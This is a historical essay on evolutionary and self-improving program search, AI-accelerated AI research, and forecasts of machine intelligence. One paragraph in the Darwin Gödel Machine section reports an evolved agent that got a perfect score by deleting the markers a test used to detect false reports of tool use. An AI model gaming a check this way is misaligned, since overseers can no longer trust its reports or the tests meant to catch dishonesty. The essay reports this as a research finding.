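In 1969 Minsky and Papert expected little from perceptrons with many layers. On one reading, the results of 2026 refute that judgement outright, because networks with many layers have now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century. The networks were trained by a form of hill-climbing that comes with no general guarantee, and no programmer wrote down rules for proving the theorems.

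The other reading is that the networks succeeded once people gave them what the critics had said was missing. Minsky and Papert thought judging connectedness required a serial procedure with a little memory, and language models do much better when they can write out and keep intermediate steps. Minsky wanted machines to describe a scene in symbols, and ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of them. Outside tools also helped. Claude produced a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, but according to TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, several earlier attempts had failed, and Anthropic succeeded only after giving Claude a program that helps agents choose the next step.

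The second reading is right about how these systems work, and the theorems on fixed depth support it, but it is a weaker defence of the forecast. The serial program in the 1969 book was written by people who already knew how to test for connectedness, and Minsky and Papert doubted that a network could learn much without a good deal of structure of that kind. Language models, however, learned to produce their own steps. Lean only checks arguments for errors, and the set-up that took Astra from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent added only storage.

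## Programs that evolve and improve programs, 1975 to 2026

Language models have also revived evolutionary search, the other old way of building machines that improve. In the 1950s Friedberg's machine did worse than random guessing, and Bremermann's populations later got stuck on small problems. Over the next fifty years researchers found better ways to select and combine programs, but the changes they tested were still mostly blind.

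### Selection and crossover

John Holland set out the genetic algorithm in his 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, usually written as strings of 0s and 1s. In each generation it scores every string and picks parents at random, favoring those with higher scores. Crossover then cuts two parents at the same place and joins the first part of one to the second part of the other. An occasional mutation flips a single bit. Holland later proposed breeding rules this way to overcome the brittleness of expert systems.

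Suppose the score is the number of 1s, and the population is 111000, 000111, 100000 and 001000. The scores are 3, 3, 1 and 1, so in each draw the first two strings each have a 3 in 8 chance of becoming a parent and the others each have a 1 in 8 chance. Cutting the first two in the middle and swapping their second halves gives 111111, the best possible string, and 000000, the worst. There are five places to cut, so one crossing in five between these parents produces the best string. Mutation alone would have to flip the last three bits of 111000. If each bit has a 1 in 100 chance of flipping, that happens about once in a million copies.

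Crossover works well here because each half adds to the score separately. If the score instead measured how well the two halves matched, 111111 and 000000 would both be perfect, and crossing them in the middle would produce two of the worst strings.

Holland expected crossover to assemble good solutions by combining short pieces from different strings. In the early 1990s he, Melanie Mitchell and Stephanie Forrest tested this on a problem they had designed to suit crossover. Each string had eight blocks of eight bits, and a block counted only if all its bits were 1. The genetic algorithm took about 61,000 trials on average to complete all eight blocks. A program that flipped one random bit at a time, and kept the change unless the score fell, took about 6,200. One reason was that copies of the first string to complete a block tended to take over the population, which also spread that string's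 wrong bits in other blocks.

Evolutionary methods were still useful in engineering. In 2006 NASA launched three small satellites with antennas that an evolutionary program had designed. But an antenna design is a short list of lengths and angles, not a computer program of the kind Friedberg had wanted to evolve.

### Koza's program trees

John Koza, a former student of Holland's, applied selection and crossover to programs in his book *Genetic Programming* (1992). He represented each program as a tree, in which every operation branches into its inputs. Crossover swaps a branch of one tree for a branch of another, so the child is always a program that can run, though it may do nothing useful.

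Exclusive-or is again a good example. The program "(A or B) and B" gives the right answer in two of the four cases, and "not (A and B)" in three. If crossover swaps the last B of the first program with the whole of the second, one child is "(A or B) and not (A and B)", which is right in all four cases, and the other is "B".

Campaigne had suggested in 1959 that evolution might do better with whole subroutines than with single instructions. Koza tested a version of this idea on parity by letting subroutines evolve along with the programs that used them. The table gives his estimates of how many programs a search needed to try for a 99 per cent chance of success.

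| Inputs | Without subroutines | With subroutines |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96,000 | 64,000 |
| 4 | 384,000 | 176,000 |
| 5 | 6,528,000 | 464,000 |

Going from four inputs to five multiplied the work of evolving a parity program by 17 without subroutines and by less than 3 with them. This was progress on the problem of scale that Campaigne had described, although a programmer could have written the same program in a minute.

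In 2003 Koza and colleagues listed 36 results they considered competitive with human work, including electrical circuits that reproduced patented inventions. Some of their runs used a cluster of 1,000 computers. Genetic programming did not go on to produce ordinary software. Evolved programs tended to accumulate code that did nothing, and swapping branches between two long programs usually broke both. Each run also started again from random programs, so solving one problem helped little with the next.

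### Programs that only had to survive

Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, gave his programs no task. In Tierra, which he described in 1991, programs copied themselves in a shared memory, and the system deleted old and faulty ones to make room. Random errors changed the copies. Ray wrote the first program, which had 80 instructions, and designed the instruction language so that random changes would break a program less often than in ordinary machine code.

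Parasites soon appeared in Tierra. Some had only 45 instructions and no copying routine, so they used a neighbour's. Resistant hosts followed, and then programs that exploited the parasites. One program could copy itself with only 22 instructions. Barricelli had seen parasites among his numbers in the 1950s, but Tierra's were working programs. Ray hoped that complexity would keep growing, as it had in life on Earth, but it didn't. The programs got good at copying themselves and exploiting one another, and short programs often had the advantage.

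A later system, Avida, gave its programs extra running time for performing logical operations. The hardest was to tell whether two bits were equal, the reverse of exclusive-or. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues reported that 23 of 50 populations evolved this operation when simpler ones were also rewarded. None of 50 populations evolved it when it was the only one rewarded. Minsky had recommended a graded series of problems in 1961 for much the same reason, but in Avida a person still had to choose the series.

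### Edits written by a language model

In 2022 Joel Lehman and colleagues at OpenAI replaced random mutation with a language model trained on changes programmers had made to real code. In one test they put up to five bugs into a working program that computed the parity of four inputs, and measured how often a single mutation repaired it. Each added bug cut the success rate of random mutation by a large factor, and the rate was zero with five bugs. The language model's success rate dropped noticeably only at the fifth bug.

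Lenat had asked for this in 1980, when he said that evolution needed knowledge of which changes were plausible. He expected people to write that knowledge down, but the model learned it from the code.

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a much more powerful system, which they built at Google DeepMind. It works in a loop:

1. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a second program that scores any candidate. The starting program can be crude, provided it runs.
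2. The system draws a parent from its database of earlier programs, along with a few others for inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model proposes an edit, naming the exact lines to remove and the lines to put in their place. A fast version of Google's Gemini model supplied many of the ideas and a slower, stronger version supplied fewer but better ones.
4. The evaluator runs the new program. Easy tests come first, so a bad candidate costs little, while a promising one may use 100 hours of computing.
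5. The program goes into the database with its scores. Later draws favour high scores, but the database also keeps programs of different kinds, partly in separate populations, so that one early success does not take over as it did in Holland's test.

DeepMind's earlier system of this type, FunSearch, evolved functions of up to 20 lines and used millions of language model outputs. AlphaEvolve evolves code hundreds of lines long and uses thousands of outputs. AlphaEvolve also works better with stronger language models, while FunSearch gained nothing from larger ones.

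### What AlphaEvolve found

Multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices (tables of numbers) takes 64 multiplications by the method taught in schools. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Some methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they can't be applied recursively to larger matrices. With recursion, the saving grows with the size of the matrices. A 1,024 by 1,024 matrix can be treated as a 4 by 4 matrix of blocks, nested five deep, so multiplying two of them takes 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, about 10 per cent fewer.

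AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for matrix multiplication methods, rather than evolving the methods themselves. It started from a standard program that searches by following gradients and improved it through 15 successive edits. The evolved programs, which still used gradients to find the methods, improved on the best known result for 14 matrix sizes.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of them and beat it in about 20 per cent. Several gains were very small. On a problem posed by Paul Erdős, it lowered a bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. In 11 dimensions, it found a way for 593 spheres to touch a central one of the same size, one more than the previous record.

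The engineering results mattered more to Google. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that an evolved rule for assigning jobs to computers recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing capacity. Another evolved program made one of Gemini's core calculations 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. Gemini proposes AlphaEvolve's edits, so it helped speed up the training of a later version of Gemini.

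These two figures also show that the help was limited. A calculation that runs 23 per cent faster takes about 19 per cent less time, so it can have accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that, so further gains would have to come from many other parts of the process.

The approach does not depend on one company's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer must still provide expert instructions, some initial code and the evaluator before the loop can start. The evaluator can be hard to get right. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that specialists who used AlphaEvolve spent many months identifying constraints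 they had not thought to state and finding scores that led the search to valid solutions.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve edits whatever program a user gives it but does not change itself. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a more ambitious system, the Gödel machine, which would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change would help. Nobody could build a practical one, because such proofs can almost never be found. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test of whether the change helped.

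The system evolves coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model with fixed weights and ordinary code that supplies its tools and controls its workflow. The first agent could only run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent examines records of its attempts at benchmark problems, proposes one improvement, and makes it in a copy of its own code. If the copy runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its test score.

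After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a set of real software problems called SWE-bench, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The later agents had tools for viewing and replacing particular lines, and they made several attempts at a problem and had a model choose the best. Human engineers had already thought of these techniques, and the best agent scored about as well on SWE-bench as the best open-source agent designed by people.

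Some of the measured gain came from selecting agents on a small test. The score rose by 24 percentage points on the 50 Polyglot exercises used during the search, but by 16.5 on the full set. But most of the improvement was general. An agent evolved on SWE-bench with one version of Claude raised the score of a newer version from 19 to 59.5 per cent. The agent also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, which was not used to evolve it.

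Zhang and colleagues ran two comparisons to find out which features of their system mattered. In the first, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon levelled off. This suggests that agents which had become better at coding also became better at improving agents. In the second, the system kept only the latest working version, so one bad change made later progress harder. The best SWE-bench agent descended from two versions that had scored below their parents. A method that accepted only improvements would have discarded those versions and could have got stuck, as Bremermann's populations had.

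The test can also steer the search in the wrong direction, as Friedberg's success numbers did. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had run a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect false reports.

The archive, the rule for choosing parents and the language model all stayed fixed. Later systems have loosened some of these restrictions. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), judges an agent by its whole family of descendants. An agent that scores 40 but has descendants that reach 60 is a better parent than one that scores 45 and whose descendants do no better. Hyperagents, a 2026 successor from Zhang and colleagues, loosens the restrictions the most. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), its agents can edit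 the procedure they use to modify themselves, and it produced gains in several fields besides coding.

### What replaced blind mutation

One change from AlphaEvolve's work on matrices shows why a language model makes better mutations than a random process. The evolved program gives its optimiser a new setting, weight decay, and defines the range of that setting more than a hundred lines away. Making only the first change would crash the program, and making only the second would have no effect. This is the same problem as Bremermann's pair of switches. Random mutation would have to insert exactly the right text in both places at once, whereas a model trained on a great deal of code has learned that the two lines belong together.

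In Turing's plan for child machines, a person traced each weakness to its cause and thought of a fix. The agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine does this job itself, and uses records of its own failures to propose each mutation.

Evaluation has changed much less. Friedberg's monitoring routine checked whether a bit was in the right place, and AlphaEvolve's evaluator may train an entire model, but both need a score that a computer can calculate without help. Novikov and colleagues say that this rules out using AlphaEvolve for tasks that require experiments by hand. A language model can grade a quality such as simplicity, but the search then depends on how well the model grades.

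### How far AI speeds up AI research

AI developers get most of their help from AI by using agents to write code and run experiments, rather than by evolving programs. This work contributes to the agents' successors. The most detailed outside study of it is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent 11 weeks on the study, had access to internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

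METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the caveat that a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included.

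METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI. On that estimate, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central claim. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted this and argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap.

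Employees reported a far larger effect on their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that users of the best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Either they overestimated, or the overall pace depends on more than the work that AI speeds up. If AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and the rest no faster, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration within a year, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more data arrived.

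It also found that AI was mostly assisting people and not yet contributing much on its own, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. In the reply reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish interpreted METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

The companies' safety policies have begun to reflect the change. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first of its released models to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement.

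### Judging research proposals

Models have done less well at deciding what research to try. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, with no experiments to help them. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of the 92 pairs of proposals, while another researcher would have agreed on an estimated 77 per cent. Guessing would score between about 40 and 60 per cent nineteen times out of twenty, so the best score was barely better than chance. Models that led on other tests, such as Claude Opus 5, scored close to 50 per cent.

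People also found this hard, and agreement among researchers was just 53 per cent before the discussions and before Baig and colleagues kept only judgements made with strong confidence. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with a considered opinion, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were better. Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap. When both proposals in a pair answered the same question, models seemed to pay too much attention to how closely each one answered it. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on pairs that answered different questions.

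In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one of its makers distinguishes research taste where results are easy to verify from taste where they are not, and doubts that training on one hard-to-verify benchmark would carry over well to others. AlphaEvolve relies on results being easy to verify. It can still succeed with thousands of mediocre ideas if its evaluator is accurate and takes little compute.

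### Is this the evolving machine?

In 1966 Minsky expected machines to evolve rapidly once they could improve themselves and their models of themselves. There is a fairly strong case that this has begun. An agent that reads the record of its failures and rewrites its own code has at least a crude model of how it works, which Friedberg's machine lacked. The comparison with a fixed agent showed that its improvements help it make more improvements. At Anthropic, a looser version of the same process that involves people has probably doubled the pace of progress on some kinds of task.

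However, people chose the goal of every system described here, wrote the tests, and built the archive from which the Darwin Gödel Machine draws its parents. The language model that supplies the mutations was trained on code written by people, so the machine's evolution, unlike Barricelli's, does not start from nothing. The agents change their tools and procedures but not the language model's weights, which hold most of their ability. And if models judge proposals little better than chance, a laboratory run by models would need people to choose its projects or enough computing power to try most of them.

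The objection about goals goes too far, however. Nobody could tell whether Babcock's automaton of 1960 worked, because it had no goal. The evolved programs and the weights of the models that edit them are self-organising as the term was used then, because their useful structure came from experience. Minsky's self-improving machine is a stricter standard, which present systems meet only partly, and mainly where a computer can score the result.

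## Forecasts of machine intelligence since 1980 and how they fared

After the disappointments of the early 1970s, AI researchers grew wary of setting dates for human-level machines. Muehlhauser reports that a search for forecasts by individuals found only three published between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where a machine would match the brain. They had little to do with the expert systems that companies were buying at the time.

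### Moravec's comparison with the brain

Moravec estimated how much computing the brain does and when computers could match it. He started with the retina, which biologists understood fairly well. In a 1998 article he estimated that the retina detects edges and movements about ten million times a second, and that a robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina would therefore take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 100 trillion instructions a second. Moravec expected computers of that speed to be cheap in the 2020s.

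His 1988 book *Mind Children* had used a lower figure, 10^13, and forecast that a $10 million machine would reach it before 2010. The forecast came true early, in 2003, when Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Apple desktop computers into a machine of roughly that speed for about $5 million. But the machine was no more intelligent than other computers of its day.

The method assumes that computing will keep getting cheaper, that the rest of the brain works about as efficiently as the retina, and that the right programs will be written soon after the hardware is available. The last assumption was the weakest. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, called this type of argument "Moore's law hence AI", after the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They thought people could predict "grind" (steady work by many engineers) but not insight,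 so anyone who uses the argument first has to show that AI needs no new insights. They gave the Riemann hypothesis as one example of a problem whose solution nobody could date.

Moravec's figure also leaves out the computation needed for learning. Training GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations, which would take a machine performing 10^14 operations a second about a century. Moravec was still right that slow hardware was a large part of the obstacle. The deep networks of 2012 used ideas from the 1980s on vastly faster computers.

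### Ninety-five dates

Armstrong and Sotala used a collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level intelligence. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. The most common predictions were for 16 to 25 years ahead, made in 21 of the 62 forecasts they attributed to experts and 13 of the other 33. They concluded that experts did no better than anyone else. They also tested the idea that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, and found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

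They added that 15 forecasts that had already failed were spread out much like the rest. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a forecast made in 1990 for 2050 could not have failed by 2012, so the failures were bound to be mostly short-range.

The comparison between experts and others rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used one that recorded whether a forecast relied on expert authority rather than, say, a model or an argument. Moravec and I. J. Good each appeared in both groups, and Brad Darrach, the journalist behind the disputed Minsky quotation in *Life*, was in the expert group. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because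 the data were public.

Armstrong then redid the analysis with four groups. One consisted of people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the breadth of human ability.

| Group | Forecasts 10 to 25 years ahead | Forecasts more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
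| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The forecasts still clustered, but they now differed between groups. People working on AGI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did. Optimists are more likely to choose such work, so this difference does not show which group knew more.

In *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the research group AI Impacts describes removing duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries and adding some missing forecasts, which left 65. Forecasters before and after 2000 placed machine intelligence about equally far in the future, which is not very surprising because most of the 65 forecasts were made within twenty years of one another. People making public statements also gave dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people did in surveys.

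Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the 65 forecasts came from three sources: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that the writer Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. He lists another 29 as "other", which would make 75 forecasts in total. The 29 should probably be 19, because the three groups add up to 46, which is 71 per cent of 65. Either way, the collection contains far fewer independent opinions than it appears to, because many of the forecasters had been reading and arguing with one another for years.

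### What researchers say when someone asks them

Surveys collect predictions from researchers who may not have chosen to publish a date. Relying on these predictions means assuming that the researchers know something useful about the future of their field, that they understand the question in the same way, and that their individual errors partly cancel out.

AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015, since updated) lists 20 surveys. It includes one from 1972 and then none until 2005, when 26 people, few of whom worked in AI, gave a median date of 2085. Surveys from 2009 to 2013 gave dates between 2035 and 2050 for a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI, but many respondents were enthusiasts. Walsh (2017) points out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that the best-known of these surveys had 170 respondents, of whom 72 came from a conference on AGI and only 29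 were leading AI researchers. In Walsh's own survey, the median date was 2061 among AI experts, 2065 among robotics experts and 2039 among non-experts.

The largest series of surveys began with *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). In 2016 they wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before. They asked most respondents when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which they called "high-level machine intelligence". They asked a smaller group when machines could do the same for every occupation. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*), and AI Impacts ran it again in December 2024. The last two columns of the table give the year by which the combined answers implied a 50 per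 cent chance.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The figures for 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, which AI Impacts published only in September 2026. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its sample.

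The gap between the last two columns is hard to defend. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it was between 56 and 104 years later. People who got the occupations question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then tried to think of an occupation that machines would take over very late, which may have brought difficult cases to mind. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and this may also have affected the answers.

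A smaller change in wording also affected the answers. The researchers asked some people in which year the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and asked others how large the chance would be after a set number of years. Someone with a definite opinion should give consistent answers to both. In 2023, however, answers to the first question put a 50 per cent chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, while answers to the second put it 34 years away. The published dates combine both sets of answers. They also depend on which curve analysts fit to each person's three answers and how they average the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines these choices.

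Forecasts also varied with where respondents had studied. In 2016, those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, and those from North America in 74. Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference. Many researchers seem to have had no settled view and to have worked one out while filling in the form. The date from a single survey is therefore weak evidence, but a change between surveys with the same wording is more informative. The date barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier over the next year, during which ChatGPT appeared.

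Forecast dates had not always moved earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of some of the people who had answered in 2016. As a group, they had moved their date from 2062 to 2076, although the sample was too small to rule out chance.

### Things that happened sooner than expected

Nobody can yet say which survey was right about human-level AI, but forecasts of narrower achievements can now be checked. Many people once thought that computers would take a very long time to beat the best Go players. In 1997, after Deep Blue's victory at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years to beat people at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, guessed that it would take about ten more years. AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that combined neural networks with search, beat the champion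 Lee Sedol in March 2016.

Forecasts about mathematics were further off, and unlike the earlier ones they were numerical. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid for a forecasting contest that included MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time solved about 7 per cent of them. The forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7 per cent by the end of June 2022 and about 50 per cent by 2025. A Google model reached 50.3 per cent in June 2022.

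These contests score forecasters on questions whose answers will be known fairly soon, and give more weight or prominence to those who do well. The most successful are called superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites evidence that they stay accurate over several years of questions about world politics. Using them to forecast AI assumes that this skill carries over to a field that may have no similar past cases to count.

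In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts how likely it was that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent. Two well-known writers on AI risk had also estimated the chance, Paul Christiano at 8 per cent and Eliezer Yudkowsky at 16 per cent or more. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

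Events with a probability of 2.3 per cent sometimes happen, so one such result does not prove that a forecaster was careless, but the errors kept going the same way. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that researchers surveyed in December 2024 did not expect AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven of the most famous in mathematics, until about 2054. Todd adds that AI solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Two months later, the proof that Alpöge found with Claude settled another, the Riemann hypothesis. Todd had given such a result a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027.

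Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the milestones in the 2022 survey with events up to early 2023. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and met five milestones that the researchers surveyed had expected to take between four and ten years. They also thought an AI that could win the World Series of Poker was five years away, although one had beaten leading professionals in 2019. This suggests that their forecasts were wrong partly because they didn't know what AI could already do.

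Forecasts by the same kind of researchers in 2016 had seemed much better. Of the milestones whose outcome Alexander could judge, the researchers had put six too early and six too late, and they had correctly expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023. Alexander suspects that this was partly luck, because people tend to say a moderately hard task is five to ten years away whenever someone asks. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical milestone date moved three years later, even though AI had made great progress.

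### Things that happened later than expected

Forecasts about driverless cars were mostly too optimistic. In 2016 John Zimmer, a founder of the taxi company Lyft, expected most of its rides to be in self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the roads the next year. Neither happened. By October 2020 the technology worked well enough for Waymo, a sister company of Google, to open a taxi service without drivers to the public in part of the Phoenix area. Extending it to other cities took years, because a car has to cope with rare situations and changed conditions everywhere it goes, and a mistake can kill someone.

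Researchers have become more cautious about driving too. In 2016 they gave an even chance that AI would drive a truck better and more cheaply than people by 2027, but in 2022 and 2023 they gave later dates. They were also wrong about some trivial things, such as the video game Angry Birds. In 2016 they were 90 per cent sure that AI would have beaten its best players by early 2023, but it had not.

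In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, a year after the six-month deadline. Even this comparison favours the forecast, because Amodei seemed to be talking about code in general and Anthropic is one of the companies that use AI most.

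It is also hard to say exactly when Anthropic reached the mark. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, as saying in January 2026 that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. The filing gives only "over 90%" for September 2026, eight months later. The two figures may measure different things. Neither measures AI's share of all the engineering work, since engineers still decide what to build and check the results. In January 2026 Amodei made a stronger forecast, that AI would do most software engineering from start to finish in six to twelve months, or by January 2027.

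Todd compared several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had expected it slightly too early. He suggests that what those executives expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Amodei's first forecast, if read as a statement about Anthropic, fits the upper end of that range.

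Todd's conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI depends on the choice of forecasters and questions. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, collected forecasts for 2025 from people who chose to take its survey. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Respondents typically expected machines to surpass people at every cognitive task by 2030. Most forecasters Todd examined were also right to expect no large effect on employment or economic growth by late 2026.

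### Extrapolating the length of tasks

A newer forecasting method measures what AI can do instead of how fast computers are. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50 or 80 per cent. This number has doubled every few months, so forecasters extend the trend.

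Forecasters have to assume that the trend will continue, that the test tasks resemble real work, and that a particular task length marks the ability they are interested in. The AI Futures Project wants to know when AI will become an "automated coder", so useful for coding that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo changed two of his assumptions between December 2025 and April 2026. He reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80 per cent reliability, from three years to one, and his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

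According to Todd, the best 80 per cent horizon reached three hours in April 2026. A working year, about 2,000 hours, is between nine and ten doublings away. At the revised rate of one doubling every four months, horizons would reach it in the middle of 2029. Kokotajlo's earlier assumptions required about eleven doublings of 5.5 months each, which would take until 2031. The project's model also allows the doublings to speed up. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that people disagree so strongly about this that the date can change enormously. They are not sure that any finite task length would be enough.

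Kokotajlo and his colleagues now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers. He thinks it currently makes them twice as fast, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. He assumes that the gain, which is the speed-up minus one, doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, which puts the arrival of an automated coder in May 2028.

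The date also depends on how much AI already speeds up programmers, which nobody knows well. In a METR study, AI made them between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, though METR thinks this is too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees put the figure at about 4. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, while starting from 4 moves it to September 2027. The gap is only 20 months because exponential growth quickly makes up for a low start, provided the growth continues.

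### The forecasts of 2026

Kokotajlo also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates programming and then its own research in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. They later raised this estimate to about 75 per cent, then revised it in August to a range of 70 to 90 per cent. Revenue grew faster than in the scenario. According to Todd, the scenario projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at an annual rate of about $65 billion.

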